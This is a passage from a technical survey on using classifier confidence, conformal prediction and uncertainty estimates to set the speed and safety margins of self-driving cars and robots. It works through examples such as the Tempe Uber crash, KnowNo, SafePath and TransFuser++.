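Doubling the obstacle probability then lowers the best speed by 21 percent, and multiplying it by eight halves the speed. The table compares this rule with the others for a top speed of 50 km/h, with costs set so that 50 km/h is the best speed at q = 0.001. For simplicity, every obstacle is assumed to require a stop, so the weighted speed is 50 km/h times the confidence that the road is clear.

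| Confidence that the road is clear | Hard threshold at 0.90 | Tiers at 0.99 and 0.90 | Weighted speed | Lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 0.98 | 50 km/h | 35 km/h | 49 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 0.91 | 50 km/h | 35 km/h | 46 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 0.89 | 20 km/h | 20 km/h | 45 km/h | 10 km/h |

The hard threshold changes the speed by 30 km/h between the last two rows, although noise might explain the difference in their scores. The weighted speed is smooth but barely changes, because it doesn't account for how much worse a crash is than a delay. The cost-based rule slows the car early and is less sensitive to poor calibration than a threshold. If the true obstacle probability were 3.6 times the stated one, the car would drive about one and a half times as fast as it should. The speeds depend on invented costs and on the assumption that the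 car hits the obstacle without braking.

A vehicle can also leave more room around whatever it cannot predict, instead of slowing everywhere. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) develops such a rule for a car that meets human drivers at junctions. The rule uses confidence in a network that predicts how another driver will steer and accelerate, not in an image classifier. The controller works out every position the other car could reach under the predicted actions and keeps at least 1.5 metres away from all of them. When confidence falls, the controller allows for a wider range of actions, so the region it avoids grows.

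Nakamura and Bansal calculate confidence by comparing predictions with what the driver does. At each step, the controller considers two versions of the network's prediction, the original and one with a wider spread, and calculates how likely each made the driver's actual action. Suppose the network predicts an acceleration of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the wide version has a standard deviation of 2, and the controller starts by giving each a probability of 50 percent. If the driver then accelerates at 3, the probability of the wide version rises to 94 percent, and the controller increases the predicted spread by a factor of 1.8. In their example, a driver makes an unexpected U-turn. The controller detects a possible collision two seconds earlier than it would without the confidence estimate, and the car it controls stops in time.

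Two seconds is a long time at a junction, and this kind of confidence can fall even if the network's own output stays certain. But it relies on quick feedback. A driver's next movement immediately shows whether the prediction was good, whereas a car may not detect that "clear road" was wrong until it hits something. Nakamura and Bansal also assume perfect information about the car's surroundings and the other vehicle's position, so their result is weak evidence about perception errors.

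### Smoothing, hysteresis and needless braking

Any of these rules can make a car drive jerkily if the score flickers. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 has a low score for no good reason, and no two of these frames are consecutive, a hard threshold makes the car brake about 11 times an hour.

Smoothing replaces each score with a running average. A common version adds 20 percent of the new score to 80 percent of the previous average. Suppose confidence in a stop sign jumps from 0 to 0.9 and stays there. The average doesn't pass 0.75 until the ninth frame, after 0.3 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time.

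The same average behaves differently when the controller tracks the probability of clear road. If that probability falls from 0.98 to 0.40, the average drops to 0.86 on the first frame, below a threshold of 0.9. After the probability recovers, the average needs nine frames to climb back above 0.9. The car therefore slows quickly but takes longer to speed up again, which is a sensible bias. However, a single bad frame still triggers the brakes. Waiting for three low frames in a row removes isolated glitches and delays braking by only 1.3 metres, but it doesn't filter out a shadow or a reflection that lasts a second.

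Hysteresis means using one threshold to start slowing and a higher one to speed up again. With a single threshold at 0.90, scores of 0.91, 0.89, 0.92 and 0.88 produce a new command on every frame. If the car slows when the score falls below 0.90 and speeds up only when it rises above 0.95, the same scores make it slow once and stay slow. Hysteresis delays the return to speed but not the slowing, so its drawback is lost time.

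The longer a car waits before braking, the slower it must drive to stop in time. In the stopping-distance table, a filter that adds one second raises t from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which lowers the safe speed with 20 metres of clear road from 46 to 32 km/h. A designer who adds the filter to prevent needless braking must therefore either make the car drive slower all the time or accept that it sometimes won't stop soon enough.

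### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph under computer control, with a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes a record of how the system labelled her.

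| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
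| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needed about 43 metres to stop, so it had more than three seconds to begin responding. It failed to do so in time because the software discarded an object's movement history every time the label changed, and so could not determine that she was crossing. The label "other" expressed the most doubt but led to the least caution, because the software treated objects with that label as stationary.

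The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance would have required decelerating at more than 8 m/s², above the system's limit of 7. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in emergencies so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company told the NTSB it was worried about false alarms causing extreme manoeuvres. During that second the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres. The software could then no longer avoid the crash within its limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown.

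Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase was just as restrictive. At 5 m/s² of extra braking per second, reaching 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, more time than the car had before impact. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, removed the one-second pause, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. In Uber's own simulation, later software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

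In hindsight, a rule that slowed the car when labels kept changing might have prevented the crash. About 3.8 seconds before impact, after several changes of label, the car was about 72 metres away. With a half-second delay and moderate braking at 4 m/s², it would have stopped in about 60 metres. But such a rule would also slow the car for every harmless object whose label kept changing, including many outside its lane. The timeline gives labels rather than confidence scores, so it cannot show what a softmax threshold would have done.

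Even slowing down might have saved the pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly so that the two systems' radars wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo simulated braking from 1.4 seconds before impact, assuming ideal sensors, with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17 of them, the car missed her because it arrived later and she had moved out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

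Uber had some reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the crash, its test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so the same change might do more harm at 45 mph.

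The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber relied on her to intervene while the software waited, and she looked up about one second before impact.

### Confidence is not danger

At Tempe the labels were unstable, but a stable and confident label can mislead a controller too. Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, tested a four-legged robot with a camera and a small robot car without one. A vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, described the scene for both and gave each object a confidence value. A separate program calculated where each robot could end up and blocked unsafe movements. These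 are the averages for the detected objects:

| Object | Detections | Mean confidence | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 456 | 0.870 | 0.91 m |
| Chair | 404 | 0.842 | 3.19 m |
| Cabinet | 113 | 0.613 | 1.00 m |

People and cabinets were about equally close, but the model's confidence was much higher for people. A rule that shrinks the safety margin as confidence rises would therefore have left the least room around them. Such a rule wrongly treats confidence in any label as a reason to go faster, when only confidence in "clear" is. Under the cost rule, a probability of 0.87 for "person" counts as a high chance of serious harm, so the robot should keep well away.

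Dwedar and colleagues calculate the margin by adding the robot's size, the error in its position, the uncertainty in the object's position, the distance the robot may travel during delays, and a fixed reserve. Confidence affects only the uncertainty in the object's position, which also depends on the error in projecting an image position onto the floor. They gave the 89 detections without a usable confidence value the largest uncertainty allowance, because discarding them would have removed real obstacles from the map.

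The study also gives every moment a risk score. The lowest confidence among the visible objects explained 9.1 percent of the variation in that score, and the distance to the nearest object explained 36.8 percent. The correlation with confidence was positive (0.301), so risk tended to be higher when confidence was higher. A rule based on low confidence relies on the opposite relationship. Dwedar and colleagues conclude that confidence alone cannot set the margin.

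The comparison between 9.1 and 36.8 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper never gives a formula for the risk score. If the score includes distance, which seems plausible for a measure of danger, distance would explain much of it by construction. The data also come from only 65 seconds of recordings in four settings, at 30 frames a second. One setting, following a person at close range, had by far the highest average risk, and that alone could produce much of both correlations. The table of people and cabinets is enough to argue against confidence-based margins, and it doesn't depend on the risk score.

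The safety program's apparent steadiness also needs careful interpretation. The program kept the same decision between 98.4 percent of successive frames, changing it 31 times in 65 seconds. But Dwedar and colleagues allow about 1.2 seconds for a full decision, most of it for the vision-language model. If the program made a new decision only every 1.2 seconds, it made about 54 in total, and more than half differed from the previous one.

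In one of the four settings, the hazard was a descending staircase, so there was no object to which a confidence score could apply. The robot faced the staircase for 361 frames, and the obstacle check detected nothing in its way in any of them. The robot stayed put because a second check required its path to remain on floor that the system had positively identified as safe to cross.

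## Thresholds with statistical guarantees

The check that kept the robot off the staircase let it move only where there was positive evidence of safe floor. A designer can apply the same rule to a confidence threshold, letting the robot act on a score only if answers with that score were right often enough on held-out data. A classifier can look better on a finite sample than it is, so the designer also needs a limit on how far its true accuracy could fall below the observed accuracy.

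### A certified accuracy for each bin

Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, calculate such limits in four steps:

1. Divide the range of confidence into K bins.
2. Run the classifier on held-out images and count the answers and the right answers in each bin.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the accuracy in each bin.
4. Divide the allowed failure probability δ equally, so that each bin's interval may be wrong with probability δ/K.

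A Clopper-Pearson interval contains every accuracy that is reasonably compatible with the number of correct answers observed. To find its lower end, the engineer calculates the chance that a classifier with a candidate accuracy would get at least that many answers right. If the chance is less than half the interval's failure probability, the candidate is too low. The upper end uses the same cutoff, but with the chance of getting at most that many right. Because these binomial probabilities are exact, the method works even when the classifier made no errors, a case in which the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" gives an interval of zero width.

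The division in step 4 makes all the intervals hold at once, because the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the chance δ that the held-out sample was misleading and "approximately" refers to the width of the intervals.

Suppose a designer uses ten bins and an overall failure probability of 0.05, and the top bin holds 500 answers, all of them right. The bin's share is 0.005, and half of that is 0.0025. A classifier with accuracy θ gets 500 out of 500 right with probability θ⁵⁰⁰, so the lower end of the interval is

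$$\theta = 0.0025^{1/500} \approx 0.988$$

A perfect record on 500 images therefore certifies an accuracy of only about 98.8 percent. A single error would lower that to 98.4 percent. With no errors, one bin with the full 0.05 would certify 99.3 percent, so dividing the 0.05 among bins accounts for nearly two fifths of the perfect record's shortfall from 100 percent.

At 98.8 percent accuracy, a system that decides ten times a second could make an error every 8.4 seconds, or about 430 an hour. The classifier may be far more accurate, but 500 images are too few to establish that. To certify at most one error an hour, the designer would need about 216,000 answers in that bin with no mistakes, and the answers would have to be independent, which successive video frames are not.

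Park and colleagues tested the intervals on ImageNet with 20 bins and 20,000 held-out images, and the intervals contained the accuracy measured on new images in every bin. They also used the intervals to choose between a fast network and a slow one. The system accepted the fast network's answer above a confidence threshold and otherwise ran the slow network. The slow network erred on 22.3 percent of images, and they allowed the system up to 2 percentage points more. The certified threshold gave an error of 23.3 percent and saved 32 percent of the computation. A threshold based on each bin's plain average saved more but gave an error of 24.5 percent. That is 0.2 points over the limit, which could be chance with 10,000 test images.

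### A robot that brakes and ends the run

In another experiment, Park and colleagues set a braking threshold for a simulated robot moving through furnished rooms. One network uses camera images to steer the robot towards its goal. A second network uses the same images to estimate the probability that the next action would leave the robot unable to stop safely. If this estimate reaches the threshold γ, the robot brakes and the run ends, so the robot continues only while the network's confidence that the action is safe stays above 1 − γ.

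Without the brake, an unsafe run passes a critical moment, the last one at which braking would still work. With the brake, the same run becomes unsafe only if the second network misses that moment. This gives the bound

P(unsafe run with the brake) ≤ P(unsafe run without it) × P(network misses the critical image)

An engineer can measure both factors by letting the robot run without the brake. Two Clopper-Pearson intervals, each allotted half of δ, give an upper limit for each factor. Since a higher γ means fewer needless stops, the engineer then picks the highest γ that keeps the product of the two limits below the tolerated rate of unsafe runs.

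In the experiment, the steering network was unsafe in about 70 percent of runs. To reduce that to 10 percent, the second network could miss at most about one critical image in seven.

The guarantee assumes that the robot meets the same kinds of rooms and starting positions in use as in calibration, and that it starts from a position where it can still stop in time. It also assumes that braking is safe, which is reasonable for a slow indoor robot but not for a car in a motorway lane. The guarantee also requires the robot to stay stopped once it brakes. Until it first brakes, it behaves as it would have without the second network, so the calibration runs remain a fair sample of what it meets. If it drove on afterwards, it would reach positions it never reached in calibration.

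The proof also requires images from the critical moment, but Park and colleagues describe taking them from the first unsafe state of each run. If that state is already a collision, the robot would brake too late even if the network recognised every such image.

With 20,000 calibration runs, a 10 percent limit on unsafe runs and δ = 0.01, the certified threshold met the safety target, but fewer runs reached the goal. A fixed threshold of 0.5 did not meet the target. Plain bin averages did about as well as the certified limits, as one would expect, because the intervals are narrow with so many runs. The guarantee matters more with only a few hundred runs, but it would then cause many more needless stops. All the runs took place in a simulator, and Park and colleagues make no claim about whether the results transfer to a real robot.

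### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches its guarantee to a set of answers instead of a single one. The method is called "split" when the engineer keeps part of the labelled data out of training for calibration. For each of n held-out images, the engineer records a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct class. A high score means that the classifier thought the truth unlikely. The engineer sorts the scores and takes the one at position k as the cut-off:

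$$\hat{q} = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here α is the tolerated error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the prediction set contains every class whose predicted probability is at least 1 − q̂. The set contains the true class with probability at least 1 − α. In conformal prediction, this probability is called coverage.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new image comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined order. The chance that it falls within the first k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The proof does not require the classifier to be calibrated or even accurate, but a poor classifier produces larger sets.

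Suppose there are only 19 held-out images, and their three highest scores are 0.45, 0.62 and 0.80. The table applies three targets to the softmax vector from the first example, which assigns 0.66 to clear road, 0.24 to pedestrian and 0.10 to debris.

| Target coverage | Position k | Cut-off q̂ | Probability a class needs | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Clear road |
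| 95% | 19 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Clear road, pedestrian |
| 99% | 20 | None | 0 | All three classes |

A controller can act if only one option remains and request help otherwise. With this vector, it would keep driving at 90 percent coverage and request help at 95 percent. At 99 percent it would always request help, because the required position is 20 and the list has only 19 entries. A target error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 held-out images, which is 949 for the cost rule's threshold of 1/950.

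The stated coverage is also an average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn. With 19 images and a target of 90 percent, about one engineer in twenty would get a cut-off whose true coverage is below 77 percent. A larger sample or a stricter target reduces this risk.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this rule in a system called KnowNo. A language model proposes up to four next steps for a robot, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model's probabilities for the five answer letters serve as confidence. If the prediction set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, a person chooses. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan fails only when the correct option is missing from the set, so the guaranteed coverage is also a guaranteed success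 rate.

Coverage is lower over a whole task than at each step. If each of ten steps has 95 percent coverage and their errors are independent, all ten sets contain the right option only about 60 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest confidence in the correct option at any step. Scoring whole tasks also accounts for how the robot's actions affect what it sees next, because the calibration tasks contain only correct earlier steps and the robot stays on such a path until its first mistake.

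In 50 trials, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, with a target success rate of 75 percent. It completed 74 percent of the tasks, compared with 38 percent without help, and asked for help in 58 percent of the steps and 92 percent of the trials. In a kitchen task tested without the physical robot, switching to a language model that favoured certain answer letters raised the help rate from 67 to 86 percent, but the system still met its success target. KnowNo dates from 2023, and newer models might ask for help less often. The guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is correct, so it does not cover objects that the camera system missed or mislabelled.

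*SafePath* (Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea, 2025) applies a similar rule to driving. It uses one language model to propose several paths and another to choose among them, with a conformal cut-off to remove unlikely choices. If the remaining paths are similar, the car takes the one with the fewest predicted collisions. If they differ too much, or none remains, a person takes over.

On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes, SafePath's average collision rate was 0.13 percent, compared with 0.27 percent for DriveVLM, a planner based on a vision-language model. The test was open-loop, which means it checked whether a planned path would hit other road users in recorded data over the next three seconds. The car didn't drive the planned path, so other road users couldn't react to it.

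The conformal step accounts for only part of the improvement:

| Planner | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| First language model alone | 0.44% |
| With choice of the path with fewest predicted collisions | 0.20% |
| With the conformal step as well (SafePath) | 0.13% |
| VAD-Base, a planning network without a language model | 0.22% |
| DriveVLM | 0.27% |

Doula and colleagues obtained the 0.13 percent collision rate with α = 0.3, which guarantees only that the set contains a safe path 70 percent of the time, so the low rate does not come from the guarantee. They also set the similarity requirement low enough that the car never asked for help, so the result does not test asking for help when in doubt. When they applied KnowNo's rule to the driving task, every decision went to a person, even at a coverage target of 50 percent.

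A set that contains a safe path may also contain unsafe ones, so the guarantee carries over to the car's final choice only if similar paths are equally safe. Doula and colleagues assume they are, but they measure similarity by comparing the paths as text, and two descriptions could be almost identical even if one path clips a parked car. In a small closed-loop test of ten simulated 100-frame sequences, SafePath succeeded 98 percent of the time and an earlier language-model planner 73 percent. The test did not include a version of SafePath without the conformal step.

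### What an average guarantee permits

A coverage guarantee applies to the average across all cases. If 1 percent of frames show a pedestrian, a classifier could leave "pedestrian" out of the set in every one of them and still reach 99 percent coverage. Similarly, if a tenth of the driving takes place at night, coverage of 99 percent by day and 59 percent at night averages to 95 percent.

An engineer can calibrate each class or condition separately, but then each needs enough data of its own. With twenty held-out pedestrians, the formula can guarantee at most about 95 percent coverage for that class. Separate calibration also protects only the groups that someone thought to define, and a dangerous subset, such as people partly hidden behind signs, may have no label in the data.

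The coverage guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the robot acts alone. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 cases the set holds two options, including the right one, and the robot asks for help. In the other 400 it holds one option, which is wrong 100 times. Coverage is 90 percent, but the robot is wrong in a quarter of the cases in which it acts alone. The bins of Park and colleagues are more useful here, because each has a guarantee on accuracy among answers with a particular range of scores. But the accuracy in each bin is still an average over all driving conditions.

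The controller can also change the data that the guarantee depends on. Suppose a tenth of the frames from a calibration drive show parked vans, and the classifier errs on 8 percent of these frames and 1 percent of the others. Its overall error rate is 1.7 percent. If the car now halves its speed beside vans, it records twice as many frames of them. The error rate per frame rises to 2.3 percent, even though the classifier and the street are the same.

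If the engineer knows how the mix of frames will change, they can correct for this by weighting the calibration data. In the example, each van frame would count twice. Park and colleagues mention such weighting as a possible extension to handle distribution shift. They note that if the weights are unknown, the engineer has to estimate them and allow for the estimation error. Weighting cannot help with situations absent from the calibration data.

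Changing the control rule changes the data, which may require a new threshold, and the new threshold changes the rule again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses this loop by combining repeated updates of the control policy with a form of conformal prediction designed to withstand adversarial changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) applies the iterative approach to controllers with mathematical safety conditions. Robust conformal methods generally keep their coverage only while the data shift by no more than an assumed amount.

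### Thresholds that adjust during use

A controller can adjust its threshold after seeing the results of its decisions, instead of predicting how the data will change. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes methods like this, which learn a decision rule afterwards, from methods that correct for the agent's influence in advance.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use a single number λ that sets how boldly the system acts. It could be a speed or a confidence threshold. After each decision, the controller observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and compares it with the tolerated average ε:

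$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\varepsilon - \ell_t)$$

The step size η determines how fast the controller adapts. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a decision with a loss of 1 lowers λ by 0.095, and a decision without loss raises it by 0.005. After a loss of 1, the controller therefore remains more cautious than before until it has made 19 decisions without loss.

Adding up the updates shows that the average loss after t decisions is exactly ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt). It can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling. Lekeufack and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a cautious enough setting, λ_safe, exists. If the system stays at or below it for K decisions, its average loss over those decisions must be no more than ε. The bound is then

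$$\text{average loss} \le \varepsilon + \frac{(\lambda_1 - \lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta + K}{t}$$

The bound holds even if new data differ from earlier data or an opponent chooses them. But it limits only the average loss over past decisions. With ε = 0.001, a starting value 1 above λ_safe, η = 0.1 and K = 30, the fraction is 40/t. At ten decisions a second, the bound then allows 76 full losses in the first hour, 40 of which could come at the very start.

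A limit on the failure rate suits a conveyor belt better than a road. A dropped item does little harm and the system detects it at once, but even one collision with a person is too many. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a belt that sped up until a robot arm failed to grasp 5 percent of the items. Their rule held the failure rate to that limit without being given the relationship between speed and failures.

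Their test with pedestrians shows the difference. A simulated robot crossed a busy square with a target distance of 2 metres from the pedestrians. The pedestrians came from one recorded video, so they could not react to the robot.

| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Smallest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m | 4.06 m |
| Adaptive, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m | 3.30 m |
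| Adaptive, η = 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m | 3.79 m |
| Adaptive, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m | 3.60 m |
| Always cautious | Never arrived | No | 2.27 m | 6.29 m |

Every planner in the table kept an average distance of more than 2 metres, including the two that collided. Adapting quickly helped the robot avoid people, but the guarantee about the average cannot explain why. A planner that adjusted the size of its prediction sets took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every step size tested. Its sets sometimes grew so large that they left no path, so the robot stopped and people walked into it.

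The rule also works only if the loss can be observed. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) applies the method to groups of agents, where the true outcome becomes known after a delay. That works for distances to other robots or pedestrians, which sensors can measure a moment later, but a mistaken "clear road" classification may give no feedback before a crash. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) includes costs in the online adjustment, but giving a collision more weight does not make it observable in advance.

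### Controllers built for bounded perception error

Another approach is to design the controller to tolerate some perception error instead of using a confidence threshold. If a camera system's estimate of a car's position in its lane can be off by up to half a metre, the controller can steer so that the car stays in the lane for any error within that range.

Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, first collect pairs of true and perceived positions. From these they fit a statistical model that gives, for each perceived position, a region that should contain the true one with 95 percent probability. The region is larger where perception is less reliable. They then train a controller together with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the lane and zero at its edge. For every position in the region, the controller's command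 must satisfy

$$\dot{h} + 0.1\,h \ge 0$$

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. As the car nears the edge, h may fall only ever more slowly, so it never reaches zero.

If the region always contains the true position and the condition holds everywhere, the car stays in its lane indefinitely. Neither premise is certain. Sun and colleagues warn that the 95 percent guarantee applies to each position separately, and that a guarantee for a whole trip would need further theory. At ten estimates a second, a 5 percent failure rate means the region misses the true position about once every two seconds on average. The car may still stay in its lane after a miss, but the proof no longer applies. The training procedure checks the condition only at sampled positions, so the condition may fail at others. A region around a position also cannot represent a pedestrian whom the network failed to detect.

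One study tested lane keeping in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a network that finds lane markings in camera images. Each run started with the car in a position where it would leave its lane within a second if nobody steered. A controller that treated the perceived position as exact left the lane within ten seconds in 61 percent of runs. Controllers that allowed for perception error left the lane less often, and they needed fewer training samples to achieve this when the training procedure collected extra data where its first attempts had failed.

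## What happened when vehicles and robots slowed down under uncertainty

A car that drives more slowly will usually have fewer collisions, even if it slows down at random moments. Halving the speed over a tenth of the route adds 10 percent to the journey time, and driving 9 percent slower all the way adds about the same. An uncertainty signal is useful only if slowing down in response to it prevents more collisions than spreading the same delay over the whole journey. To test this, researchers have to let the signal control the vehicle's speed, count collisions, and compare the results with those of a vehicle that is equally slow overall but ignores the signal, and they have rarely done all three.

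### A racing car with five speed tiers

Manchingal and colleagues' driverless racing car slows down by multiplying the requested wheel speed at each step by a percentage that depends on the entropy of its road-layout classifier. The last column shows how many equally likely layouts would give the same entropy.

| Entropy (bits) | Speed command | Equally likely layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% | Up to 4.6 |
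| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% | 4.6 to 4.9 |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% | 5.3 to 6.1 |
| 2.6 and above | Stop | 6.1 to 7 |

The car steers by the cones, but the classifier's uncertainty is supposed to slow it down. With seven layouts the entropy cannot exceed 2.81 bits, so the rule starts to act only when the classifier's probabilities are nearly uniform. If it gives a probability of 25 percent each to a medium left, a hard left, a medium right and a hard right, the entropy is 2.0 bits and the car continues at full speed, although left and right are equally likely. With six equally likely layouts, the entropy is 2.58 bits and the car still drives at 60 percent of full speed. In the test images where the network mistook a hard right for an easy left, the average entropy was 2.31 bits, which would reduce the speed by only a fifth.

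Manchingal and colleagues show the speed commands from two drives. On a regular track, the command followed the planner's requested speed for the first 35 seconds, dipped briefly during the next 15, and came close to zero at times between 50 and 80 seconds, in tighter or more ambiguous sections. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, the command stayed well below the requested speed for much of the drive.

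These traces show that the software does what its designers intended, but not that it reduces errors or crashes, because Manchingal and colleagues don't report how many cones the car hit or how often it left the track, with or without the rule. They also don't compare the car with an equally slow one. Some of the slowing happened in tight sections, where a rule based only on how sharply the planned path curves would also have slowed the car.

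### Averaging over target speeds

TransFuser++, the driving network that averages its candidate speeds, provides a more direct test of softmax confidence. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained it in the CARLA simulator to imitate an expert program that chooses one of four target speeds: 29 km/h for normal driving, 18 at intersections, 7 near pedestrians, and 0 for a stop.

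Its predecessor, TransFuser, predicted waypoints, which are the positions the car should reach at fixed times. Waypoints combine the path with the speed, and the network outputs only one set even when several futures are possible. If a green light may be about to change, the expert drives on in some training examples and stops in others, and the predicted waypoints fall in between. Jaeger and colleagues extracted speeds from TransFuser's waypoints and found that they covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h, although the expert used only four speeds. The network had learned to slow down under uncertainty, although nobody had designed it to. In one case a cyclist cut into the car's path, and the car stopped in time because it was already driving slowly.

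TransFuser++ predicts the car's path separately from its speed. For speed, a softmax classifier gives a probability for each target speed, and the car uses the weighted average. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, from the highest speed to the lowest, the car would aim for 21.7 km/h instead of the most likely speed, 29 km/h.

Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rules and the older waypoints on 16 routes in two towns that the networks had not seen in training. They trained three networks of each kind and tested each one three times. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for every infraction.

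| Output | Driving score | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Most likely speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Average speed | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Averaging the speeds instead of taking the most likely one cut vehicle collisions by a third and raised the driving score by 10 points, well beyond the variation between trained networks. The softmax values therefore contained useful information for control, at least in this simulator. The waypoints, which involved accidental averaging, gave about the same score and somewhat fewer vehicle collisions.

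It is less clear that the benefit came from slowing down at the right moments. Averaging lowers the speed whenever 29 km/h is the most likely choice and any other speed has some probability. The comparison didn't include a car that always drove a few km/h below the most likely speed. Averaging can also make the car less cautious. If the classifier gives a stop a probability of 0.6 and normal driving at 29 km/h a probability of 0.4, the most likely speed is 0 but the average is 11.6 km/h.

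The probabilities also depend on how developers weight the training examples. According to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), the loss for TransFuser++ weights each target speed in inverse proportion to how often it occurs, and a low weight on braking frames lets the network easily ignore short braking phases. For example, if the expert drove at 29 km/h in 80 of 100 similar frames and stopped in the other 20, equal weights would make 0.20 the stop probability that minimizes the loss, for an average speed of 23.2 km/h. If each stop counted half as much, that probability would fall to 0.11 and the average speed would rise to 25.8 km/h. Even a perfectly trained network would then assign too high a probability to normal driving.

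Better training data can matter more than the rule for slowing down. In the CARLA driving simulator, the expert that networks learn to imitate has access to everyone's position. By default, it slowed down for pedestrians about to step out from behind a parked vehicle, before the network could see them. Networks trained on data adjusted for this had about a quarter as many collisions with pedestrians.

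### Braking when sampled plans disagree

In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) kept the part of TransFuser++ that processes camera and laser data but replaced the planner with a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible plan. Their system, EnDfuser, produces 128 plans from 128 different noise samples, each plan covering the next two seconds. If the plans agree, the situation probably allows only one sensible action.

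The controller calculates the speed that each of the 128 plans implies, then the variance of those speeds. If the variance exceeds a threshold, the car brakes to a stop. Otherwise it follows one of the plans. Like a softmax score, the variance measures doubt about speed. Producing the plans takes little extra time because a graphics processor can generate them in parallel. With 128 plans, the system handled 29 frames a second, compared with 33 for TransFuser++.

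The best threshold, 0.4 (m/s)², is strict. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 metres per second, or 2.3 km/h. If 127 plans continue at 8 metres per second and one stops, the variance is 0.5 (m/s)², so the car brakes.

Wintel and colleagues tested the rule on two sets of CARLA routes, LAV and Longest6. The LAV routes are in towns that were absent from training, while the Longest6 routes are in the training towns but have denser traffic. Each row of the table averages 27 evaluations, nine for each of three trained networks.

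| Routes and rule | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV, no rule | 76.4 ± 5 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV, threshold 0.4 | 78.1 ± 4 | 98.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
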